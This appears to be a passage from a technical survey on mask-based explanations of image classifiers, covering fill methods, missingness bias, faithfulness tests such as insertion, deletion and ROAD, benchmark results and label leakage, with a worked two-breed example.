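When the class score is a probability, a sparsity penalty favours evidence that distinguishes similar classes, because once a distinguishing facial mark is visible, showing the body that the classes share adds little to the score. A coverage penalty restores the shared evidence to the mask, unless the coverage measure is itself contrastive.

Some coverage measures are contrastive even though their definitions don't mention a rival class. Kelly and Chockler's complete explanation, for example, must be both sufficient and necessary for the winning class. Hiding the facial mark makes A and B tie. If B had even a slight advantage elsewhere in the photograph, hiding the mark would change the winner to B, and the mark alone would be a complete explanation, even though the body supplies most of A's logit.

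Completeness, as Zhang and colleagues define it, also depends on the set of classes. They tested COMET on an8Flower, a collection of synthetic plants in which each class has one of six colours on either the flower or the stem. The rest of the plant is green. COMET's maps highlighted the coloured part and left out the green part, which doesn't help to identify the class. The green part is like the dog's body in a classifier with only breeds A and B. A coverage penalty based on information about the label can restore evidence that some classes share, but not evidence that all of them share equally.

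The weights matter as much as the kind of penalty. If COMET's published settings applied to the two-breed example, the area penalty would not apply to the first 10% of the image, which is enough to show the facial mark and a sixth of the body. Showing the rest of the body would improve the other two terms by about 2 points but add 25 to the area penalty. This assumes that the predictor and detector respond to the regions in the same way, and that the body's evidence is spread evenly over its pixels. Even with a strong coverage term, a strict area limit can keep most of the shared evidence out of the mask.

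Stalder and colleagues note that the Explainer's masks for some animals often focus on the head, despite the entropy term. They suggest this is because the head is unobstructed in most training photographs of animals. But the area penalties may also have removed shared evidence, a possibility they didn't test, since their classes include cats, dogs, horses, cows and sheep, whose bodies are more alike than their heads.

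### Effects of tighter limits and weaker coverage

In the supplementary material for *SSplain*, Sunger and colleagues compared limits of 75%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 10% of the non-zero pixels. Below 50%, adding the highest-ranked pixels restored less of the classifier's accuracy, removing them reduced it less, and the selected vessels were more fragmented. They used 50% as the default for retinal images and 25% for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

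These results come from 100 test images. Some of the decline may also be due to the tests, which need a ranking of all pixels. With a limit of 10%, the mask should be at or near 0 on at least 90% of the non-zero pixels, which leaves little basis for ranking them. A tighter limit can therefore lower a test score even if the mask hasn't selected worse evidence. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers for extremely large images, encounters the same problem with an L1 penalty. It adds a second, dense estimate to rank the patches that have the same value in the sparse one.

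Zhang and colleagues measured how well COMET's masks matched the pixel-by-pixel object maps supplied with ImageNet-9. The match became much worse when they set the coverage weight a to 0. It was best with an area weight of 100 or 1,000 and a threshold of 10% or 20%. They also trained a version whose detector kept learning from the hidden regions instead of staying fixed. On ImageNet-9, this lowered the match from 76.4 to 71.4 (out of 100) and the accuracy from 94.3% to 92.8%. They explain that such a detector adapts to noise in the hidden regions and becomes less able to find real evidence there. On NICO++, which has 60 classes, however, the learning detector raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.4%.

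A mask that matches the object better doesn't prove that the hidden region is unimportant to the classifier. Vandenhirtz and Vogt built a version of COMET that inverts the mask before it reaches the classifier. On ImageNet-9, only 24% of the inverted mask fell on the object, compared with 64% of the original, but accuracy was nearly the same (94.3% with the inverted mask and 94.1% with the original). They attribute this to COMET's intermediate mask values, which darken the hidden pixels without removing the differences between them. A classifier can still use those differences even if a person can't see them.

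The original experiments seem to contradict this. When Zhang and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels, accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell to 10.6%, about chance for nine classes. The two experiments are hard to compare because they used different classifiers, and because Vandenhirtz and Vogt used the loss from COMET's published code after finding that the version in the paper performed much worse. Masking selected pixels also differs from inverting a soft mask. Still, the detector's loss measures what the detector can recognise in the complement, and the predictor may be able to use evidence that the detector misses.

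### Objects of different sizes

A single value of λ penalizes every pixel equally, whatever the size of the object. Suppose a second photograph shows the breed A dog from twice the distance. The body covers 7.5% of the image and the facial mark 1.25%, but assume that both still add the same amounts to the logits. With the log-probability as the class score and no coverage penalty, the body stays in the mask while λ is below 1.47, compared with 0.37 in the original photograph. At λ = 1, the mask therefore includes the distant dog's body but not the nearby dog's.

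The classifier uses the same evidence in both photographs, but showing the body adds less to the penalty when the dog is far away. Someone comparing the two masks might therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier relies more on the body in the distant photograph. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one level of sparsity is difficult to apply to targets of varying size.

Fixed mask areas also don't account for differences in object size between photographs. When Fong and colleagues tested how well their masks located objects, they used areas of 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image for PASCAL VOC. They reduced these to 1.8%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% for COCO because its objects are smaller, but within each collection they used the same set of areas for every photograph.

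One solution is to choose λ separately for each image. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* does this for a regression. The method divides the image into 256 patches, hides random groups of them 1,023 times and records the logit of the target class each time. It then fits a regression with an L1 penalty to estimate each patch's effect on the logit. It chooses λ, the strength of the penalty, from 30 values by cross-validation, which tests how well estimates from some of the random masks predict the logits for the others. This criterion is harder to apply to a mask optimised directly for one image, because there is no comparable set of held-out measurements.

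Vandenhirtz and Vogt let the user set how certain the classification must be instead of how much of the image to show. Their method, P2P, divides each image into about 100 regions of similar pixels. A selector chooses which regions to show, and a classifier trained with it receives only those. During training, the program draws a random area limit between 5% and 100% for each image and passes it to the selector, so the selector learns to work with any limit in that range. For a new image, the program raises the limit step by step until the classifier gives some class at least the probability the user set.

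The program checks only whether any class is probable enough, not whether a particular class is. Otherwise the predicted class would help to determine the pixels that are supposed to explain it. The results for different levels of certainty were as follows:

| Required certainty | ImageNet-9: image kept | ImageNet-9: accuracy | ImageNet-9: share of mask on object | ImageNet: image kept | ImageNet: accuracy |
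|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 15.2% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 48.3% | 68.7% |
| 0.90 | 18.9% | 91.0% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 69.8% |
| 0.95 | 22.4% | 92.8% | 73.7% | 63.0% | 70.1% |
| 0.99 | 30.2% | 94.4% | 69.3% | 73.0% | 70.2% |

On ImageNet-9, doubling the visible area raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, but a smaller share of the mask fell on the object. On the full ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, showing another quarter of the image raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

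With a required certainty of 0.80, P2P showed about three times as much of an image for ImageNet as for ImageNet-9. Vandenhirtz and Vogt explain that this certainty is harder to reach with 1,000 possible classes. Similar breeds probably also contribute, because ImageNet-9 groups many similar classes together, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the number of classes.

In the two-breed example, the required certainty determines how much of the photograph the program reveals. The facial mark alone gives A a probability of 0.787, which is enough for a threshold of 0.75, but a threshold of 0.80 would also require the body. With a threshold of 0.90, the program would keep revealing regions until the whole photograph was visible, because the full image gives A only 0.879.

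Vandenhirtz and Vogt tested whether the flexible limit matters by fixing the area at the average that P2P had used for each dataset. Accuracy fell, which suggests that some images need more area than others. Fixing the area at 20% put a larger share of the mask on the object. They recommend a stricter limit for users who care more about the location of the mask than about accuracy.

### The order in which evidence disappears

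A researcher can compute masks for a range of λ values, rather than a single value, and observe which regions disappear as the penalty on area increases. In the two-breed example without a coverage penalty, the body disappears once λ exceeds 0.37 and the facial mark once it exceeds 17.2. Adding a coverage penalty with μ = 0.1 raises these thresholds to 1.70 and 21.2 but doesn't change the order in which the regions disappear.

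A coverage penalty can reverse the order when the regions have other sizes. If the body covered only 5% of the image, as the facial mark does, the body would still disappear first at low μ. Above μ = 0.23, the facial mark would disappear first, because leaving out the body would expose 4 points of A's logit, while leaving out the mark would expose only 2.

Optimising masks at a series of fixed areas gives similar information. Fong and colleagues found that the foreground was usually enough for the classifier to recognise an ostrich, and a distinctive part, such as the nose, to recognise a dog. In photographs with several impalas or spiders, larger masks added evidence from more of the animals. The researchers optimised each mask separately, so a larger mask doesn't have to contain all the pixels of a smaller one. They then summed the masks and smoothed the result to make one heat map, which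 gives the highest values to pixels that appear in several masks.

Recording the class score on the complement at each step is also useful. For the porcupine photograph, Fong and colleagues found that once about 20% of the image was visible, the complement scored about the same as a completely blurred image, so little evidence was left outside the mask. In the two-breed example, the facial mark already gives A most of its original probability, but the complement still has a logit of 4 for A. B's logit on the same complement is also 4, so the evidence missing from the mask is shared by both breeds.

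## Filling in the removed pixels

In the porcupine photograph, the complement scored about as low as a completely blurred image. This means that little evidence remained outside the mask only if blurring removes almost all the evidence. But Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, completely blurred 2,000 ImageNet photographs using a blur radius common for masks, and ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes.

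The two-breed example has so far assumed a neutral fill. Real fills aren't neutral, and the outline where the fill meets the photograph can also affect the classifier's output.

### What each fill removes and leaves

Agarwal and Nguyen also compared four fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They outlined each bird with a segmentation network, filled in the outlined area and ran Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier, on the result. The classifier identified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly. The table gives its accuracy on the filled ones. It also lists the distorted copies that SEAMS uses as distractors, which were not part of this experiment.

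| Fill | What it removes | What it can leave or add | Accuracy without the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Fine texture and sharp edges | Coarse shape and colour | 26.4% |
| Constant grey | Everything inside the area | A sharp outline and a patch of grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | The object, if background replaces it | New content that may itself be evidence | 8.9% |
| Noise | Everything inside the area | A sharp outline and an unnatural texture | 4.4% |
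| Distorted copy of the photograph | Original position, orientation and colours | Fragments of the same objects | Not tested |

Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that inpainting removes a bird's features more effectively than blur or grey. Low accuracy alone doesn't show that a fill has removed the bird's features. Noise gave the lowest accuracy even though the bird's outline was still visible, so it may have disrupted recognition of the whole image as well as hiding the bird.

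In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured two effects of 11 fills. They used the fall in the classifier's logits to estimate how much information each fill removes. They also measured how far the filled image lies from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The classifier's output is less reliable for images far from the training data, which are called out of distribution. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also pushed images further out of distribution.

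For most of the fills, the classifiers confidently predicted a class even when the fill covered the whole image. A grey or black area can resemble something in the training data, even if it looks empty to a person. In one example from *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a satellite image classifier still gave a class a score of 0.38 when black covered most of the image.

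Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate fill for each classifier. They optimise an image until the activations entering the classifier's last layer are all zero, which leaves only the constants b(k) in the logits. This fill achieved a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training data. However, it is neutral only as a complete image. When part of a photograph is visible, the earlier layers combine it with the fill, and the result may not be neutral.

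### Generated content

An inpainter is a generative network that fills a hole with content that suits the surrounding pixels. Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove features consistently with the standard axioms of probability is to average over the values the removed features are likely to have, given the features that remain. An inpainter approximates this average with one plausible completion.

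Inpainting works better for deletion than for preservation. Agarwal and Nguyen tested the inpainter DeepFill-v1 on 50 bird photographs. When they removed the bird, it produced a realistic background. When they kept the bird and removed the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scene. A preservation mask usually hides most of the image, so it requires the harder kind of inpainting.

They then added the inpainter to a deletion mask that starts empty and grows until the class probability falls to chance. The resulting boxes missed the object in 24.0% of images, barely fewer than the 24.4% with blur, but the masks varied less when the researchers changed the mask's resolution.

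Newer generators have similar problems. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to repaint important patches so that the picture shows the classifier's second choice. The method repaints at most half of the image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often just adds another object. It also leaves out classes that Stable Diffusion can't draw reliably, including many fine-grained ones. Generated fills are therefore least dependable in cases such as similar breeds.

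An inpainter can also restore what the mask was meant to hide. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), an inpainter called LaMa redrew hidden rose hips from small traces left at the edge of the mask. Extending the hidden area by a few pixels prevented this, but in a preservation mask it also shrinks the visible region. For example, a square facial mark covering 5% of a 224 × 224 pixel image is about 50 pixels wide, and losing 5 pixels on every side would leave only 64% of it.

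An inpainter can redraw an object that the mask hides completely if the surroundings make that object likely. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a mask hides the snow, the inpainter fills the gap with more snow, and the score barely changes even though the classifier relies on the snow.

### The outline of the mask

Agarwal and Nguyen found that filling irrelevant parts of an image with grey can change a classifier's output. For a photograph of a freight car, one classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.832. When much of the background was grey but the car was still visible, the probability fell to 0.003. They also examined 100,000 images made by covering parts of 200 photographs with grey, using LIME, an explanation method that hides random regions. About 20.5% of the predictions were "jigsaw puzzle", "maze"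 or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). With inpainting instead of grey, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) introduced the term missingness bias for distortions caused by the way removed pixels are filled in. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) separate the effects of the lost content, the fill colour and the mask shape. Their method, layer masking, tries to eliminate the effects of colour and shape by running a convolutional network only on the visible region.

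At each layer, the program sets the hidden positions to zero, except for a narrow band bordering the visible region, which it fills with averages of neighbouring values. This prevents a sharp edge from activating the network's edge detectors. For example, a hidden position next to visible values of 90, 100 and 110 receives 100. The program then applies the layer and updates the mask to include outputs that depend on at least one visible position. Before the final classification, it averages each feature map over the visible positions only. If a quarter of the positions are visible and each has the value 8, the average is 8, whereas an average over the whole map would be 2.

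Balasubramanian and Feizi removed 16 × 16 squares from ImageNet photographs in random order and measured the area under a ResNet-50's accuracy curve, which would be 1 for a classifier that was always right. The area was 0.181 with black squares, 0.240 with grey ones and 0.577 with layer masking. Blacking out the most important squares first gave 0.340, so it did less harm than blacking out squares in random order. They explain that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, while important regions tend to lie together.

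One experiment measured the effect of mask shape by hiding whole objects and recording the classifier's accuracy. It then repeated the test after cutting each mask into quarters and moving each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the covered area the same but removed the object's outline. Layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the intact masks and the highest with the rearranged ones, which suggests that the classifier relied least on the outline with this method. With a black or grey fill, some hidden objects remained easier to recognise, such as sunglasses, whose shape and colour both resemble a black patch. Training on images with grey patches made a ResNet-50 more robust to grey areas, but the network still used the outline for some classes.

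Layer masking could bias a learned mask in a different way, because averaging over visible positions favors small regions with dense evidence. If this averaging applied directly to the regions in the two-breed example, the facial mark alone would give breed A a logit of 2 / 0.05 = 40, while the body and the mark together would give 6 / 0.35 ≈ 17. The real effect should be smaller because earlier layers spread information between positions, but it could still exclude the shared body from a mask for A's logit. Balasubramanian and Feizi also define layer masking only for binary masks, so a gradient search would need a soft version.

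### Missing patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer can run without some of its image patches, called tokens. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that dropping the hidden tokens caused substantially less missingness bias than blacking them out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias. In its examples, vision transformers classify masked photographs correctly, while a ResNet-50 assigns them to plausible but wrong classes.

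More recent results make this claim look too strong. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that blacking out irrelevant patches of a brain scan changed a vision transformer's prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. This doesn't contradict the claim, which is about discarded patches. But they also modified the transformer to ignore hidden patches, and report that their own correction often reduced the bias further, so ignoring the patches had not always removed it. One possible reason is that each remaining token normally carries a code for its position, which means the pattern of missing positions can still affect the output.

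Their correction, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts its logits:

corrected logits = W × logits + b

They fit the matrix W and the constants b on pairs of full and masked images, so that the corrected prediction for the masked image matches the original prediction for the full one. The bias grows as more of the image is hidden, so they recommend a separate correction for each level of masking. Each correction has only 20 parameters for their four classes of brain scan, but it would have about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which would make the risk of overfitting much greater.

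MCal can't recover evidence that the mask hides. If the facial mark is missing and breeds A and B both have a logit of 4, the correction receives the same logits whether the dog is A or B. It can then only favour the breed more common in its training pairs, which could make a tie look like evidence for that breed.

### Artefacts and masks over edges

The fill and the mask's outline distort the score for any mask. An optimiser can also exploit these distortions, producing artefacts such as the swirls along the cup's rim in Fong and Vedaldi's experiment. Smoothness penalties and coarse grids suppress artefacts, but they also prevent the mask from separating a thin detail from the surface behind it.

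*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each problem. For a photograph of a barn, a pixel mask without a smoothness constraint produced the edges of a barn that did not exist in the original. For a photograph of a child playing a harp, a smooth mask couldn't separate the harp from the child.

Their method, ShearletX, doesn't mask pixels. It first rewrites the image as a sum of shearlets, which are small, elongated wave patterns with different positions, sizes and orientations. Each shearlet has a coefficient that gives its strength in the image, and the mask has one value per coefficient:

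masked image = inverse transform of [m × coefficients + (1 − m) × noise]

The noise has the same mean and variance as the coefficients. The optimiser maximises

average class probability − λ1 × sum of m − λ2 × sum of absolute pixel values in the retained image

The first penalty limits the number of shearlets. The second removes blurry areas that a few large shearlets could leave across the picture. The result shows the retained edges, textures and smooth areas of the photograph without the noise.

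For continuous images, Kolek and colleagues prove that a mask over shearlet coefficients can't create new edges. At a smooth point, the coefficients shrink rapidly as the shearlets become finer, and multiplying them by values between 0 and 1 can't slow this decrease. Digital images only approximate the conditions of the proof, so they also define a hallucination score:

hallucination score = edge pixels in the explanation but not in the photograph / edge pixels in the photograph

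If the photograph has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation has 300, of which 40 are new, the score is 40 / 2,000 = 0.02. An explanation with 40 edge pixels, all of them new, would also score 0.02. A low score means the mask created few edge pixels compared with the number in the photograph, but these could still be most of the edge pixels in the explanation.

Kolek and colleagues compared several kinds of mask on 500 ImageNet photographs. Pixel masks without smoothness constraints had very high hallucination scores, while the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues had scores close to zero. ShearletX had slightly higher hallucination scores than the smooth masks and was five times slower, but it preserved more of the class probability for the amount of image information it kept.

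ShearletX is attractive for similar classes mainly because it can separate evidence within the same pixels. A dog's muzzle may have an outline that two breeds share and a marking that only one of them has. A pixel mask has to show or hide both together, while a shearlet mask could keep the marking and drop the outline. Kolek and colleagues didn't test this on pairs of similar classes, and their objective would need a margin to favour the marking reliably.

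### How the fill can supply shared evidence

Blurring preserves coarse shape, which similar classes often share. When a mask shows only the distinguishing mark, the blurred background may therefore supply the shared evidence. None of these experiments tested this directly, but the bird experiment makes it plausible, because the classifier still identified the exact species in 26.4% of photographs after blurring. This figure may understate how much shared evidence survives, since confusing a blurred bird with a similar species counted as an error.

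In the two-breed example, suppose that blur completely removes the facial mark but leaves 3 of the 4 points that the body adds to each breed's score. Suppose also that an inpainter redraws the whole body from the face. Finally, suppose that breed B has a black coat, so black pixels in place of the body add 2 points to B's score. The optimiser again maximises the class score minus λ times the visible area.

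| Fill | Logits of A and B with only the facial mark visible | For A's logit, body stays while λ is below | For the margin of A over B, body stays while λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 and 0 | 13.3 | Never enters |
| Blur | 5 and 3 | 3.3 | Never enters |
| Inpainting | 6 and 4 | Never enters | Never enters |
| Black | 2 and 2 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

At λ = 5, a mask for A's logit includes the body when the removed pixels are replaced with a neutral fill, but leaves it out when they are blurred. The classifier uses the same evidence both times, but with blur, most of the body's contribution comes from the blurred pixels outside the mask. Kolek and colleagues avoid inpainting for a similar reason. They argue that a mask may delete relevant parts of the image if the inpainter can restore them.

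The black fill has the opposite effect on the margin. The body doesn't distinguish the breeds, but showing it removes black pixels that count as evidence for B, so the mask includes the body when it shouldn't. In a real case of this kind of confusion, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that when they blacked out prairie grouse, the classifier often mistook them for black grouse, a closely related bird.

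### Comparing masks under several fills

Optimising the mask again with different fills can show whether the result depends on the fill. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which explains classifiers through recognisable concepts, similarly applies seven fills to the same region, including blur, black and white, so that its result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one fill.

The researcher would first run the classifier on each fill alone and record the logits of both similar classes, then compute masks with blur, grey and noise, and test every finished mask on the other fills. In the two-breed example, changing the fill over the facial mark from blur to neutral lowers both logits by 3 points, which suggests that the blur was supplying shared evidence. Changing it from blur to black lowers breed A's logit by 3 points and breed B's by only 1, so the black fill must be affecting the two breeds differently.

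Masks can vary randomly between runs even with the same fill method, as those from SEAMS did. A difference between fills is therefore meaningful only if it is clearly larger than the difference between repeated runs with one fill.

Masks learned with different fills can also agree because the fills share a weakness. Blur and inpainting could both restore a dog's body and produce identical masks that omit it, so the set should include at least one fill that destroys coarse shape, such as grey or noise. Changing the fill leaves the mask's outline in place, so testing the outline's influence requires changing it separately, for example by adding small irregularities along the edge and checking whether the class score stays the same.

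## Testing whether a mask is faithful and class-specific

A mask that stays the same under several fills can still highlight pixels that the classifier barely uses, or highlight the same pixels for every class. A mask is faithful if its highest-valued pixels have the largest effect on the class score. It is class-specific if it differs from the masks for other classes as much as the classifier's evidence differs between those classes and its own.

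A classifier may rely on something outside the object, so comparing a mask with a hand-drawn outline of the object does not test whether the mask is faithful or class-specific. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) therefore proposed the insertion and deletion tests, which run the classifier on masked versions of the image.

### Insertion and deletion

The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph in order of their mask values, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. The insertion test starts with only the fill and adds the photograph's pixels in the same order. Each test's score is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels removed or added. If the mask is faithful, the probability should fall quickly in the deletion test, giving a small area, and rise quickly in the insertion test, giving a large one.

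In the two-breed example, a mask can rank the three regions in different orders. The scores below assume a neutral fill and linear interpolation between the probabilities for each set of visible regions.

| Order of regions | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Facial mark, body, background | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Facial mark, background, body | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Body, facial mark, background | 0.73 | 0.49 |

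Ranking the irrelevant background above the body lowers the insertion score by only 0.06. Once the facial mark is visible, breed A's probability can rise only from 0.787 to 0.879, so the score changes little when the shared evidence is missing. The same mistake worsens the deletion score more, because the body still helps to rule out class C after the facial mark is removed.

Deletion has a different weakness when the evidence is redundant. In the photograph of two dogs of the same breed, a mask of one dog gets a poor deletion score, even though that dog is sufficient evidence for the breed. The mask would get a good insertion score, but that score would not show that there is a second dog.

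The values used to fill hidden pixels also affect the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image because, if the first pixels added to a plain canvas form an oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant value instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings.

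*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is the better test because its early steps stay close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts far from it. For the heat maps in that paper, finer grids improved the deletion score and coarser grids improved the insertion score. A difference between two methods' scores may therefore partly reflect how sharp their maps are.

### ROAD

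Retraining a classifier on the masked images can adapt it to the fill. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the retrained classifier can then learn the class from the shape of the removed area. Suppose one class has an object on the left of the image and the other has it on the right. A good mask covers the object, and a deletion test replaces the object with grey. The retrained classifier can still separate the classes by which side is grey, so its accuracy stays high and the mask gets a bad score.

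They express the problem as a sum of information about the class:

information in the filled image = information in the remaining pixels + information in the mask − information in the mask that the filled image doesn't reveal

In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class and the mask contains 1 bit. The grey fill reveals the mask completely, so the last term is 0 and the filled image contains 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough to identify the class every time. If the fill left no trace of the mask, the last term would be 1 and the total would be 0.

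Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), replaces each removed pixel with a blend of its neighbours' values plus noise, which makes the removed area harder to detect. Rong and colleagues found that, with this fill, skipping retraining did not significantly change the results and saved up to 99% of the computation. The rankings of methods also depended less on whether the test removed the most or the least relevant pixels first. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD works only for images, because the fill relies on properties of image data.

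Filling in hidden pixels by blending their neighbours can reconstruct much of what they showed if the visible pixels are scattered evenly over the photograph. A mask can then score well because its pixels are spread out, even if they have no special importance to the classifier.

### The SEAMS benchmark

Trędowicz and colleagues used ROAD to compare SEAMS with nine other methods on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They kept the 10% or 20% of pixels that each method ranked highest, filled in the rest and recorded the probability of the original class. They also removed pixels, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the probability curve. The table gives the results for six of the methods. DAVE, LeGrad and Integrated Gradients compute heat maps instead of optimising a mask.

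| Method | Probability with 10% kept | Probability with 20% kept | Area when removing most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 80.2% | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 56.4% | 70.7% | 64.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.0% | 75.3% | 51.2 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8% | 67.5% | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 26.0% | 53.4% | 23.2 |
| Extremal perturbations | 23.7% | 47.7% | 44.4 |

With 10% of the pixels, SEAMS was 17.8 percentage points ahead of DAVE, the next-best method. At 20%, its lead over the next-best method shrank to 4.9 points. Three methods did better than SEAMS at finding pixels whose removal lowers the probability. This fits the objectives, since SEAMS optimises only for preservation, while iGOS++ also optimises for deletion.

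SEAMS might have an unfair advantage if its masks exploit quirks of the network that also scores them. Trędowicz and colleagues checked this by computing masks on one network and scoring them on another. With 10% of pixels kept, masks computed on ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, gave the original class a probability of 58.8% on that network and 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, so most of the visible evidence was useful to both.

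The same experiment used randomly scattered pixels as a control. On ViT-S/16, a random 10% of the pixels gave the original class a probability of 51.6%, only about 7 points below SEAMS and far above Integrated Gradients at 28.3%. A box in the centre of the image gave 13.5%. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that scattered pixels are the best case for ROAD's fill. Compact masks, such as those of extremal perturbations, are probably at a disadvantage for the same reason. There is no random control for ViT-B/16, so it is unclear how close random pixels would have come to the 74.2%.

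Longer optimisation also lowered the SEAMS score. On 100 of the images, the probability with 10% of pixels kept was 79.6% after both 50 and 200 steps, but fell to 73.1% after the 500 steps used for the benchmark. DAVE reached 60.9% on these images.

Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the decline to sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels. On ten images, SEAMS masks for ViT-B/16 had an average budget of 0.015 after 2,000 steps, enough for at most about 750 fully visible pixels out of 50,176. The test keeps about 5,000 pixels, so most of them must have mask values close to 0, which give little basis for a ranking. The tightest limits in SSplain cause the same problem. The SEAMS masks after 500 steps are probably less sparse, but the problem still applies.

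The lower score therefore doesn't mean that longer optimisation selected worse evidence. On an ordinary test that removed the least relevant pixels first, the score rose from 64.9 after 50 steps to 68.3 after 500. It is better to test a sparse mask at its actual size and report its area next to the class probability.

### Testing an image with another class's mask

None of these tests shows whether a mask is class-specific, because they use only the mask for the chosen class. A mask of the whole animal could do well on them for "cat" even if it were identical to the mask for "dog".

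Stalder and colleagues therefore applied the masks for several classes to each photograph, one at a time, and recorded the classifier's probability for a class that was present. They used VGG-16 and the VOC-2007 test images, binarized each mask at nine thresholds and averaged the results. With 20 classes, chance is 5%. The table shows the average probability of "cat" on photographs that contain a cat. Without a mask, the average was 72.8%.

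| Source of the masks | Cat mask | Dog mask | Bottle mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 60.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's loss, adapted | 72.6% | 59.2% | 45.8% |

The Explainer's cat mask preserves most of the cat's probability, and its dog mask removes almost all of it. With the adapted version of Dabkowski and Gal's loss, VGG-16 still recognises the cat under the dog mask. Much of this high cross-class score must come from masks that show too much of the photograph, rather than from features that cats and dogs share. Bottles look nothing like cats, yet the bottle mask still gives "cat" 45.8%, compared with 72.8% for the unmasked photograph.

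A low cross-class score doesn't prove that the classifier uses separate evidence for cats and dogs. Training penalises the Explainer for showing anything in the mask of an absent class, so its dog mask for a photograph of only a cat is probably almost empty. An empty mask hides the whole cat and brings the cat probability close to chance, whether or not VGG-16 uses the same fur and ears to recognise dogs.

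In the two-breed example, an empty mask for breed B even scores better on the test than a more informative mask that preserves B's logit. The logit-preserving mask shows the body and gives breed A a probability of 0.495. The empty mask scores better because it gives A only 0.333, which is chance for three classes.

Also recording the score of the rival class, B, under its own mask would reveal whether that mask is empty. If B's logit is 4 on the full photograph and 0 under the mask for B, the mask has lost the evidence for B. The results are most informative for photographs on which both classes have substantial scores.

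### Label leakage

A mask can also make its class look too certain. For photographs of people, the average probability of "person" rose slightly, from 69.4% to 71.0%, when the Explainer's person mask was applied. One likely reason is that the mask hides other objects that would otherwise draw probability away from "person".

The effect can be much larger for similar breeds. Suppose the dog in the two-breed example also has a mark typical of breed B, which covers another 5% of the image and adds 2 points to B's logit. The full photograph now has logits of 6 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, so A and B each have a probability of 0.50. A mask for A that shows the body and A's mark but hides B's mark gives logits of 6, 4 and 0. The probability of A rises to 0.88, although the mask adds no evidence for A.

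Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage when the mask is computed for the true class. Here the error comes from the content that the mask leaves out, whereas in L2X it came from codes hidden in the position of a single pixel. Jethani and colleagues divide explanation methods into two kinds. A class-dependent method can produce different maps for different classes on the same input, as SEAMS does for class probabilities. A class-independent method uses only the input and produces one map, as the jointly trained mask network of Formby and colleagues does.

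Their central lemma states that when a class-dependent method ranks features using the true label, the average log-probability of that label can be higher given only the top-ranked features than given the whole input.

The proof uses an input with two numbers. The first number varies between 0 and 1, the second is always 0.5, and the probability of label 1 is the average of the two. If the first number is 0.2, label 1 has a probability of 0.35 and label 0 has 0.65. The method may reveal only one number, and it reveals the first only when that number supports the true label:

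- If the true label is 0, it reveals 0.2, and label 0 keeps its probability of 0.65.
- If the true label is 1, it reveals the constant 0.5, which contains no information, and the probability of label 1 rises from 0.35 to 0.50.

Hiding one number never makes the true label look less probable than it does with both numbers visible, and sometimes makes it look more probable. For inputs whose first number is 0.2, the average log-probability rises from −0.65 to −0.52. The calculation treats the hidden number as unknown, but someone who knew the rule could work out the label from which number the method revealed.

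A second lemma shows that a class-independent method can't leak the true label on average, because selecting part of an input without knowing the label can't add information about the label. This also holds for masks of the predicted class, since the prediction depends only on the input. However, such a mask can exaggerate the predicted class's probability on individual images. These results assume exact probabilities for every set of visible features. A frozen classifier with an artificial fill doesn't provide them, so its average score could rise for other reasons even when the mask is class-independent.

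#### Experiments with clinical data

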